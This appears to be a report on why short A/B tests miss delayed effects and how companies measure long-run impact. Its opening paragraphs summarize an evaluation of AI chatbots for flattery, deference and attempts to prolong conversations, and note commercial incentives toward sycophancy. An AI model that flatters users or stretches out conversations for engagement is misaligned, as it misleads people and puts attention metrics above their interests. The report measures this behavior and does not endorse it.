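Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behavior in *EUDAIMONIA*, including flattery, deference and attempts to prolong a conversation. They gave 26 models 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real chats. The share of failed checks fell from 67.3 percent for Grok-3 to 13.8 percent for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. Claude Opus models improved only slightly between February and September 2026, from 30.8 to 28.6 percent, and the open-weight models stayed around 60 percent. Letting models reason for longer didn't help.

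The researchers selected messages that had caused earlier models to fail, so these percentages overstate how often ordinary chats go wrong. Failures were more frequent in longer conversations, so an examiner who has tested only first replies may underestimate them. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra did best on both the published messages and conversations that the researchers had kept private, so their lead isn't due only to training on the public test.

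### Pressure to use engagement signals again

After April 2025, OpenAI called thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful and said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't promise to stop using the ratings. Ratings cost a developer nothing to collect, as Williams and Carroll point out, and they suit its commercial interest in satisfied users.

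Engagement can also influence a model through product tests. The A/B tests that OpenAI described in May 2025 measured usage patterns, so a company that removed the thumbs signal from training could still select for flattery when it chose which version to launch. But a company that ignored usage altogether would risk losing users to a rival.

Giving users more control may not solve this. OpenAI planned to let people choose among several personalities. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled assistants, 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

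Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the press that companies will keep designing chatbots to hold users' attention as long as engagement is the business model. Her remark and the experiments are evidence of an incentive, but they don't show that a particular company has acted on it. To find out, an examiner can request the reward signals, their weights and the launch metrics for every release since April 2025, and check whether ratings or time spent have gained influence.

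## Why a short test misses the delayed effect

A company can run an A/B test correctly and still launch a change that drives viewers away a few months later. The most obvious cause is that the test ended too soon, but there are others that a longer test wouldn't fix. Most of the causes leave signs that an examiner can find in data the company already has.

### The test ends too early

Suppose a change to the video app has an immediate effect S on minutes watched and a delayed effect L that builds up gradually. The effect on day t is then

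E(t) = S + L(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is the time in which about 63 percent of the delayed effect arrives. Say the change makes autoplay more insistent, with S = +3 percent, L = −5 percent and τ = 60 days. Viewers watch more at once but slowly tire of the app.

Test reports usually give the average effect since the start, which after T days is

S + L[1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))]

| Day | Effect on that day | Average since the start |
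|---|---|---|
| 14 | +2.0% | +2.5% |
| 28 | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| 55 | 0.0% | +1.3% |
| 90 | −0.9% | +0.6% |
| 134 | −1.5% | 0.0% |
| 365 | −2.0% | −1.2% |

A two-week test shows a gain of about 2.5 percent, so the team launches the change. The effect turns negative near day 55 and settles at −2 percent. Even a four-month test would show an overall gain, because the early gains outweigh the later losses until day 134. The examiner should therefore ask for the effect in each week as well as the overall average.

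The sign of a delayed effect is a gain that shrinks during the test. Here it shrinks from 2.7 percent in the first week to 2.2 percent in the second, which is easy to miss. If the two-week average has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.5 points, the gain is about five standard errors from zero and looks reliable. But chance could easily explain the half-point decline, which has a standard error of about 1 point if a viewer's minutes in the two weeks are unrelated and about 0.5 points if their correlation is 0.6.

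Even if the effect clearly declines during a test, we can't tell from that where it will settle. With L = −1.25 percent and τ = 15 days, the weekly gains would be 2.7 and 2.4 percent, but the effect would settle at +1.75 percent. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) estimates long-term effects by fitting exponential curves to test results. The method recovered the right curve in a simulated 14-day test, but the simulated effect had a τ of three days, so nearly all of the change happened during the test. In the autoplay example, only about a fifth of the change happens during the test.

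A running average can also show a trend when the effect itself isn't changing. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) show four days of a Microsoft test in which the average effect climbed from a loss towards zero. Extending the trend in a straight line suggested a gain by the sixth day. They warn that such a trend often doesn't mean users are warming to the feature. The first day's average rests on little data and can be far off, and the running average moves towards the true value as more data come in.

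For a delayed benefit with S = −1 percent, L = +3 percent and τ = 60 days, a two-week test measures a loss of 0.7 percent. The company would probably drop the change, even though it would eventually have produced a 2 percent gain.

### The loss is too small to detect

Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many users. As a rule of thumb, a test needs

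n ≈ 16σ²/d²

users in each group to detect a true difference d about four times in five, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Here σ is the standard deviation of the metric, a measure of how much users differ. If viewers watch 30 minutes a day on average and σ is also 30, detecting a 1 percent change takes 160,000 viewers per group. Detecting a 0.2 percent change takes 4 million.

Detecting a loss of 0.1 percent would take 16 million viewers per group, so most companies would never see it. If fifty launches each reduce viewing minutes by 0.1 percent, the total loss is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 percent. Yet the company could truthfully report for each launch that the test found no significant harm.

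The visible sign is a gap between the gains measured in tests and the actual change. Fifty launches with a measured gain of 0.5 percent each should together raise minutes watched by 28 percent. If the actual figure has hardly moved, the tests may have overstated the gains or missed losses, though a new rival could also be responsible.

Measures of whether people keep coming back tend to move very little. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi draws on thousands of tests at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and treats their effects on sessions per user as scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 percent. A test that can detect only changes of 1 percent or more would miss nearly all of these effects. Running the test longer may not help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error did not narrow as a test went on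 and more users joined.

Some reported gains are also due to chance. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, according to Kohavi and colleagues. Suppose that at another company one idea in ten works and the rest do nothing. In 1,000 tests, about 80 of the 100 good ideas and about 22 of the 900 useless ones would show a significant gain, so more than a fifth of the apparent successes would be false.

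### Novelty and habit

Users may respond to a change because it is new or because it confuses them. On the MSN home page, Microsoft replaced the button for Outlook.com, its web mail service, with one that opened the Mail app. Sadeghi and colleagues report that clicks on the button rose by 28 percent and clicks on the whole page by 4.7 percent. Clicks on the button next to it, which Microsoft had not changed, rose by 27 percent.

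Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people who wanted Outlook.com kept clicking a button that no longer took them there, then tried the one next to it. The difference in clicks between the two versions shrank rapidly from day to day as people learned. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying more users.

Users' response to a change can fade as they get used to it (a novelty effect), or their engagement can grow as they adopt the new feature (a primacy effect). Either effect can make the first week's results a poor estimate of the long-term response, so the examiner should check how the response changes with the time since each user first saw the new version.

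A harmful early effect can also fade. In another Microsoft test, an application showed a special page about its new features the first time people opened it after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1 percent over the first three days. By the third week the estimated drop was 1.2 percent and no longer statistically significant, and Sadeghi and colleagues concluded that the change had no long-term impact on page views.

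That is probably right, since users saw the special page only once, but the numbers alone are weaker evidence. With about 300,000 users in each group, the reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points, so the third-week result is consistent with anything from a 3 percent loss to a small gain.

### A metric that rises because the product got worse

A bug in one Bing test gave users very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, queries per user rose by more than 10 percent because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent because the advertisements looked more useful beside the bad results. Query share and revenue per search were two of the company's main long-term goals, so a team that relied on the test results would have kept the bug.

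Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a bug in a search engine raises queries per session by 15 percent and lowers sessions per user by 4 percent. The test shows about 10 percent more queries per user. If 12 percent of users later switch to another search engine, monthly queries end up about 3 percent lower. The test can't measure that loss of users, because the company decides how many users each group gets.

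Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as a key metric for search, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Rising activity within each visit is a warning sign if the number of visits stays flat or falls. This check works less well for a video feed, where a compulsive habit could also raise the number of visits. Favorable numbers similarly hid a fault in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-4o update.

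Rates can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a change look worse than it is. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN page. The share of displays that led to a click fell by 40 percent because displays of the block rose by 200 percent while clicks on it rose by 74 percent. Clicks on the page as a whole stayed about the same, and revenue went up. As with a coding assistant's acceptance rate, the examiner needs both numbers behind the rate.

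### Two versions that share training data

Shared training data can make a good change look less valuable than it is, as in the earlier woodworking test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves that sharing data can also make the worse version look better.

Suppose version A of the video app always plays whatever has done best so far, while version B uses 5 percent of its places to try unfamiliar videos. A feed of familiar videos holds viewers for 30 minutes a day, a feed of the best new ones would hold them for 36, and a feed of only trial videos would hold them for 20. Running alone, A stays at 30 minutes and B reaches 35.2. In a shared test, A reaches 36 because it can play the best videos B finds without giving any of its own places to trials.

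In the test, A gets 0.8 more minutes of viewing than B, although B would get 5.2 more if each ran alone. After the company launches A for everyone, the system no longer looks for new videos. As the catalogue changes and the earlier discoveries become outdated, viewing gradually returns towards 30 minutes.

The proof covers simple algorithms that choose among a fixed set of options, but it identifies a useful condition for when a test picks the wrong version. This happens when the worse version explores too little, not when it explores too much. Companies often expand a test in stages, so an examiner can check whether the average over all users falls as the apparent winner gets a larger share of them. If it does, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

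Adding users doesn't remove this kind of error. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* simulates a platform with 1.28 million users that gives slightly more weight to viewing time, which favors long videos. When the two versions shared training data, the estimated effect on viewing time was off by about seven times the standard error the test reported. Giving each version its own data nearly removed the average error but made individual results much less reliable. With separate data, 65 percent of tests comparing two identical versions found a statistically significant difference in viewing time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

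In the field test that Brennan and colleagues studied, the new version promoted recently published content in a quarter of the countries. Viewers in the other countries also watched more of this content if their tastes overlapped with those of viewers in the treated countries. The researchers note that this before-and-after comparison isn't fully rigorous, but shared training data would produce this pattern.

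### Users who leave the data

Suppose half of the app's viewers watch 20 minutes a day and the other half watch 40. A change makes a quarter of the light viewers delete the app and affects nobody else. Average daily minutes per active user improves from 30 to 31.4, even though total viewing falls by 8.3 percent.

Counting departed users as zero avoids the error, and Sadeghi and colleagues do this where a missing value can reasonably mean no activity. They also warn about charts that follow users by days of exposure. People who have used a feature on five separate days are probably the most loyal users, so the line may rise because less loyal users have dropped out of the data rather than because users have learned.

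The visible sign is a difference in the number of users between the groups. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend checking this ratio before reading any other result, because an unexpected ratio usually means the comparison is invalid. If a company assigned equal groups and finds 500,000 users in one and 495,000 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests. A gap in the original assignment points to a bug. If the assigned groups match but the numbers of users still active in the second week differ, the change itself may be driving people away.

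The same error can occur when page loads, rather than people, are missing from the data. In one MSN test, the new version opened links in a separate tab. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.3 percent, although no page had become slower. Users of the old version returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly. The new version had 7.8 percent fewer page loads, and most of the missing ones were fast.

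Many tests identify people by browser cookies, so someone who deletes their cookies appears to leave and then returns as a new user, who may be assigned to the other group. Over several months, this mixing makes a real delayed effect look smaller.

### No comparison group after launch

In the autoplay example, the effect turns negative about six weeks after the two-week test ends. By then every viewer has the new autoplay, unless the company kept a holdout group. The company can compare this month with last month, but holidays, news and rival apps also change how much people watch. A loss that builds over several months is hard to separate from those other changes.

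The product will also have changed again by the time the autoplay effect turns negative. If the team runs one test every two weeks, it will have finished about three more by then. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that later features can interact with earlier ones, so the effect the company measured may have changed. An examiner can ask which past launches still have a holdout group.

### Records that the model has altered

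An outcome loop can distort the results of even a test that runs for years, because the model's decisions change the outcomes used to judge it. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with models that predicted which intensive care patients would die, using data from 31,269 stays, about 10 percent of which ended in death. If a model wrongly predicted death and the doctor believed it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The record then appeared to confirm the prediction, and the next model was trained on that record.

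The usual accuracy measure for such models is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. In one experiment, the AUC stayed stable over about 50 updates, while the false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept rising from 20 percent.

A model's false positive rate can rise while its AUC stays the same. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them, or 20 percent. If all 180 lose their treatment and die, the records contain only 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged. Engineers who want a false positive rate of 20 percent on the new records lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of those 720. In a new group like the original 900, the model would now wrongly flag 324 patients (180 plus 144), or 36 percent.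 It still ranks patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. Adam and colleagues also kept the older, correct records when they reset the threshold, which slows the rise.

The altered records can even make the model look better. If it had correctly flagged 60 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway, the new records would contain 240 correct predictions out of 280 deaths, and its apparent success rate would rise from 60 to 86 percent. Adam and colleagues suggest treating such a jump after deployment as a warning sign. In their tests, detecting the loop took between 20 and 440 new records.

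They call their scenario a worst case, and the loop was weaker when simulated doctors trusted the model less. The loop also depends on assuming that a wrong prediction of death comes true whenever a doctor acts on it. For the video app, the equivalent check is whether watch-time predictions become more accurate only for videos the app promotes because of those predictions.

### People who correct too soon

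Better measurements won't help much if the people reading them misjudge delays. John Sterman, who worked on the same kind of feedback models as Forrester at MIT, used a game about beer distribution to test whether people do. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders from the next, and both orders and deliveries take time to arrive. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight.

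In the beer game, customer demand changed only once, but players typically ordered far too much and then almost nothing. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman found that teams' costs averaged about ten times the benchmark he had calculated. Players tended to forget the beer they had already ordered but not yet received. Many also blamed customers for swings that their own orders had caused.

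A classroom game is limited evidence about a product team with analysts and years of data, but it suggests a mistake to look for. If viewing starts to fall two months after a launch, the team may respond with several new changes before the launch's full effect has appeared, then credit or blame whichever change came last. The examiner can check for this by comparing the dates of the team's decisions with the known delays.

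### Checklist for a favorable result

The examiner should first check the number of users in each group, because a fault there can invalidate everything else. The examiner should also look for errors before accepting a surprisingly large gain. Kohavi notes that a 2 percent rise in Bing's sessions per user would be eight standard deviations from the usual result, so a bug would be the more likely explanation.

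| Ask for | Doubt the result if |
|---|---|
| Users assigned to each version | The split differs from the plan by more than chance allows |
| Results of tests that compare identical versions | Many more than 5 percent show a significant difference |
| Effect in each week and by time since first exposure | The gain is shrinking |
| Largest loss the test can't rule out | The company wouldn't accept a loss of that size |
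| Both numbers behind each rate | The number of displays, visits or users changed |
| Visits per user | Activity rose within visits, but people didn't return more often |
| Average with departed users counted as zero | The gain disappears |
| Training data for each version | The versions shared data and the apparent winner explores less |
| Outcomes that the model can't influence | They don't improve along with the model's own accuracy figures |
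| Combined gains claimed for past launches | The actual metric rose much less |
| Plan for users without the change after launch | There is none |

The examiner should raise the need for a comparison group before the launch, because nobody can recreate one once every user has the change. Analysts can usually work out missing weekly figures or departures later from stored records.

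## Measuring the delayed effect

When an A/B test is run for longer to look for a delayed effect, its result combines the change's immediate effect on users with the effect of months of exposure to it. The delayed effect is often much smaller, and researchers at several companies have developed test designs that separate the two.

### Google's search-ad studies

People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good advertisements can have the opposite effect, called sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why they couldn't measure this learning with a long A/B test alone. The immediate effect of a change drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even a small drift can be larger than the learned effect.

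Suppose a search engine starts showing more ads. The table gives ad clicks per 100 result pages, by the version of the page people see today and the version they saw for the past three months.

| Users accustomed to | See the old page today | See the new page today |
|---|---|---|
| Old page | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| New page | 9.5 | 11.4 |

An ordinary test compares 10.0 with 11.4 and finds a gain of 14 percent. It doesn't show that the treated users have become 5 percent less willing to click. The gain would have been 20 percent at the start, and the drop to 14 percent hints at this change, but the end of a holiday advertising season could cause the same drop even if users had learned nothing.

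The post-period design compares the two numbers in the left column. Both groups first get the old page, to check that they behave alike. One group then gets the new page for several months before both return to the old page. Since both groups now see the same thing, any difference beyond chance (here, 9.5 against 10.0) must come from what the treated users learned.

The result is available only after the treatment has ended, and users may start to lose the new habit immediately. If the habit fades with a time constant of τ = 60 days, as in the earlier autoplay example, the average over a two-week post-period captures about 89 percent of the learned effect.

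Daily re-randomization makes the comparison in the right column while the treatment is still running. The company keeps a large pool of users on the old page and each day randomly picks a few to see the new page for that day only, so they still have their old habits when they use it. Their result is 12.0, against 11.4 for the steadily exposed group, again a 5 percent loss. Seasons and other updates affect both groups alike, and researchers can repeat the comparison every day to track how the learning develops. The pool has to be very large, because people who saw the new page often would start to learn from it too.

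Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads this way. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The studies typically lasted about three months, and each supplied one data point for a model that predicts learning from early measurements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to drove the learning.

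Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for this. It also found strong learned effects on smartphones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. By Google's own assessment, this was good for both users and the business.

Google identified users by browser cookies, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. The researchers' best answer to this concern is that ad quality predicted the size of the learned effect, which would be odd if faulty cookies had caused it. They also found that larger changes produced larger effects. But randomizing users can't show how advertisers respond to a change. Click rates also cover only people who still search on Google, so they exclude anyone who has moved to a rival.

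### LinkedIn's version

LinkedIn's members log in, so the company can follow accounts instead of cookies. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads from 3 to 9, where 6 was normal. Each fixed group of about a million members kept the same gap throughout. A pool of about 50 million members got the normal feed 99.58 percent of the time and a test setting the remaining 0.42 percent. A pool member would therefore see the dense feed about once in 240 visits, probably too seldom to form a habit.

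After three months, members shown the densest ads had become less willing to click on them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and denser ads still raised revenue. Most of the learned effects were still changing when the researchers reported them, so their eventual size is unknown. The experiment changed only the mobile app, so members who also used the website got a weaker treatment.

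Total interactions with the feed fell immediately under dense ads, then showed no further measurable change. The number of members who interacted kept changing, probably because infrequent visitors took longer to adjust. Heavy users account for most of a site's activity, so an examiner who looks only at total activity could miss light users gradually leaving.

### Holdout groups

A holdout group shows the full difference between having a change and never having had it. The company compares the group with everyone else at intervals, counting people who have left as zero. The comparison measures the effect of a single launch if the group misses only that one, or the combined effect of a year's launches if it misses them all. A year-long holdout can reveal the total of fifty 0.1 percent losses that no single test could detect, but it can't show which launches caused them.

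Because the comparison group is so large, the holdout needs only half as many people as each group in an equal split:

n ≈ 8σ²/d²

At an app with 100 million viewers, a holdout of 0.5 percent contains 500,000 people. If viewers average 30 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 30, as in the earlier example, the holdout can detect a change of about 0.4 percent in that average. If the withheld launches raise revenue by 5 percent, the holdout costs the company 0.025 percent of its revenue. Keeping the old version working may cost more. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, lists engineering and maintenance among the main costs.

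They also warn that the treatment often changes during a long experiment. A two-year holdout from a new design measures the combined effect of every revision made in that time, so its result may not describe the version that users have now.

### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its users, whom it selects when they open an account. The group came to about 14.5 million people, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026). The company keeps the group partly to detect whether ads begin to harm the product.

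Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries in 2022, about a quarter of them from the holdout group. They asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. Some respondents really got the offer, and 113 of them stayed off Facebook and collected the money.

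The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference well within chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of $3.06 a month due to ads to a gain of $1.25, so the experiment rules out a large loss for the typical user but not a loss of several percent. Estimates for single countries are less precise. In the United States the interval includes a loss of $12.82, about a quarter of Facebook's value to users there, according to slides on the study by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

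Users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than users without them, but the valuations show no clear loss. An examiner who had only the time figures might have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably worse. The researchers suggest that time may have fallen because ads led people to other sites.

The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would miss anyone who had left because of ads. The two groups had held their accounts for similar lengths of time, which makes it less likely that many more people had left one group than the other. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and another had worked there during the research.

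Researchers have since run a related experiment without the company's help. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid ads, cutting the number they saw by 82 percent. Their time on Facebook rose by 6 percent over six weeks, and the effect on a broader measure of engagement was similarly small after nineteen weeks.

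For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. These users eventually spent 13 percent less time on Facebook. Neither treatment changed how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook. An examiner can use an extension to test a product whose owner won't cooperate, but this one covered only desktop browsers, and up to half of the participants had dropped out by the nineteenth week.

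### Harm at Pandora and a benefit in search

Pandora, an internet radio service, found a clear delayed loss. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups heard different numbers of ads, from an average of 2.7 an hour in the lowest group to 5.0 in the highest, and listeners stayed in the same group throughout. The experiment had no post-period because Pandora wanted to measure the total effect of permanently changing the number of ads and did not need to separate out the learned part.

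By the final month of the Pandora experiment, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1 percent. A 10 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.2 percent at first and 0.7 percent by the end, so an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated the loss by a factor of three. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before leveling off. About 40 percent of the lost listening came from people who stopped using Pandora, and another 42 percent from people who used it on fewer days.

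More ads also led more people to buy an ad-free subscription, so the company recovered part of the loss. Goli and colleagues then tried to estimate the same effects without the experiment, using natural differences in how many ads people heard. Some of these methods wrongly implied that more ads would reduce subscriptions, even after statistical adjustments. An examiner who has only non-experimental records should be very cautious about both the direction and the size of an effect.

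Search ads produced the opposite result in an experiment on 3.3 million American users of a search engine. For two months in 2017, the company moved some ads from the center of the page to the side for half the users. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads. (You Might Be Surprised.)* (Kinni, 2024) reports that about 17 percent of the central ads moved. *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020) found that users who kept the more prominent ads made 2.47 percent more searches than the other half. The difference persisted after both groups saw the same page layout again, which suggests that people had learned to expect more from the search engine.

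Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that these users expressed higher satisfaction, but the experiment recorded only the users' behavior. More searches can also mean that people aren't finding what they want, as the Bing bug showed. But these users also came back for more separate sessions, and the effect was larger among those who had previously looked for a rival search engine and so could probably leave most easily. Sahni and Zhang think the ads helped users find new websites the ordinary results had missed. The newest tenth of websites gained 10 percent more traffic.

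This is consistent with Google's decision to cut mobile ads. Both companies found that people adjust to the ads they have seen, and whether removing some helps depends on how useful those ads were. Pandora's ads interrupt music, while a search ad may answer the question the user typed. An examiner therefore can't assume that a result for one kind or number of ads will hold for another.

### How often an early result reverses

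Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run ones. Microsoft, for example, found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Effects often change in size without reversing. A badge that Pinterest added to its app raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent later.

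The known reversals mostly involve content quality, heavy charging in games, or prices. Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5 percent of watch time within three weeks, but by three months watch time was higher than in the holdout group. A short test would have missed the harm from Facebook's change and rejected YouTube's beneficial one.

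The experts' view is useful evidence against assuming that every early gain is followed by a later loss, but weaker evidence that reversals hardly ever happen. Companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so few of those become long experiments, and small late losses may never reach statistical significance. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce. The experts were also mainly discussing business results such as the number of daily users, and a lasting gain in daily users doesn't show whether those users sleep worse.

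The workshop also reported that changes in ranking on social media can take about a month to produce half of their long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the effect starts at zero and follows an exponential curve, it reaches only 28 percent of its long-run size by the end of a two-week test and 88 percent by the end of a three-month test.

### Predicting the later result

When the final outcome would take too long to measure, an examiner can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later result. In cancer studies, for example, doctors use tumor size to predict deaths (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, *The Surrogate Index*, 2025). A surrogate index combines several early measurements into one prediction.

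In the 2019 version of the paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years. The estimate's standard error was 35 percent smaller than the direct measurement's.

For the video app, the examiner could use past records to estimate how users' activity in their first two weeks relates to whether they stay for six months. A two-week experiment would then show how a new version changes that early activity.

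| Days active in first two weeks | Past viewers still active after six months | Share of viewers, old version | Share of viewers, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 5–9 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 10–14 | 90% | 30% | 35% |

If we weight the second column by the shares, we predict that 57 percent of viewers will stay with the old version and 60 percent with the new one. The estimated long-run effect is a gain of 3 percentage points.

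*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind such an estimate. The first is that the groups in the short experiment are comparable, which random assignment provides. The second, called surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early measurements and background, also knowing which version they used doesn't help us predict the later outcome. The third is that the relationship between early and late behavior is the same in the experiment as in the past records. This would fail if, for example, a strong competitor had appeared since those records were collected.

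Surrogacy fails when a change affects the later outcome other than through the early measurement. Suppose the new version makes people open the app on more days by sending late-night alerts, which slowly wear them out. If the share of viewers who stay for six months is 5 points lower in every row, the true figure for the new version is 55 percent. The change has lowered six-month retention by 2 points, but the index still predicts a gain of 3. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Adding more early measurements, such as how often people mute the alerts, may reveal the problem.

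The index can also be wrong even if the whole effect passes through early activity. People with a lot of free time may open the app often and stay longer. A hidden common cause like this makes an index overestimate the effect, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). In the example, the new version moves 5 percent of viewers from the bottom activity level to the top one, where the share who stay is 60 points higher. If early activity causes only 20 of those 60 points, the true gain is 1 point, not 3.

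A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a team treats it as a target, an instance of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity. A team could then send everyone an alert every seventh day, which would raise day-7 activity without making anyone more likely to stay.

### Netflix's check against 200 tests

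An examiner should ask whether a company has compared its surrogate with real long-run results. Netflix did so in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The tests covered 1,098 changes to Netflix's personalization software. For each change, the researchers used 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured result.

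The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. But about 79 percent of changes had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5 percent of cases. Given those two shares, the methods could have agreed at most 92.5 percent of the time, so at least one of the reported figures must be slightly off.

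Of the changes that a team using the index would have launched, 79 percent also showed a significant gain at 63 days, and none showed a significant loss. These changes included 65 percent of all those with a significant gain at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing some gains is acceptable, since a company could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests and would need only 53 percent more tests to make up for the missed gains. That assumes the extra ideas would be as good as the first ones. The check is also easier to pass than it looks, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The check gives a company good reason to use two-week results instead of two-month ones for this kind of change, but no reason to expect two-week results to predict results over a year.

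Some evidence covers longer periods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang (2020) estimates a revenue gain of $4–5 million over three years at *The Boston Globe* compared with the newspaper's existing policies. Sigerson and colleagues note that decisions based on the surrogate index in Yang's study did about as well as those based on the true long-term outcome, but that the comparison had little power to detect a difference.

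The workshop participants preferred simple surrogates, often the early value of the outcome, and thought it better to learn them from past experiments than from ordinary records. Few companies have enough long experiments for that. An examiner can still check a surrogate against a handful of them, provided they tested changes similar to the one being examined, because a surrogate that works for notifications may be misleading for ranking.

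### Choosing a design

The choice also depends on how the experiment affects the people in it. An experiment can withhold a good change from some users or prolong the harm from a bad one. Facebook's experiment with quality rules left a random group with less protection from clickbait for two years, and the users in its ad-free group didn't know they were in an experiment. The volunteers with the browser extension had at least agreed to install it.

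If the suspected harm comes from a feature everyone already has, the examiner can remove or reduce it for a random group, as the search-engine experiment did. This design can't show what people would be like if they had never had the feature, but it doesn't expose anyone to more of the suspected harm. If a harm could be permanent, an examiner shouldn't let it develop just to measure it.

Before starting any study that runs for months, the company should decide what result would end it early and who has the authority to stop it. Fixes for known safety problems should go to everyone, including the holdout group.

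| Design | Expected delay | Effect size | Reversibility | Main ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-period | Weeks to months | Moderate, or small with large groups | The company must be able to restore the old version | Treated users bear any harm until the treatment ends |
| Daily re-randomization | Weeks to months | Small, if the pool has tens of millions of users | The company must be able to switch the change on for a single day | A steadily exposed group is still needed, but early results allow a quick stop |
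| Holdout from one launch | Months to years | About 0.4% with 500,000 people, in the example above | Useful when a launch would be hard to undo | The group may miss a benefit, while everyone else may suffer a harm |
| Holdout from many launches | A year or more | Individual effects too small to detect | Can't show which launch to undo | The group may miss important improvements |
| Removal for a random group | Weeks to months | Moderate, or small with large groups | Shows only what removal can repair | Some people may lose a feature they rely on |
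| Surrogate index | Longer than anyone can wait | Small, if the assumptions hold | Safest when the company can reverse the launch | A wrong prediction exposes every user |

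## Looking for effects outside the product

A company's experiments compare some of its users with others, so they can't detect any effect the product has on both groups equally. For example, if a feed changes what politicians post, people in the holdout group read those posts too.

Suppose a change to the video app makes viewers spend fewer evenings with friends. A viewer who gets the change loses 0.1 points of satisfaction with her social life, on a ten-point scale, because she stays in more. She loses up to another 0.5 points because her friends stay in, depending on how many of them got the change:

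loss = 0.1 × (1 if she got the change, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × share of friends who got it

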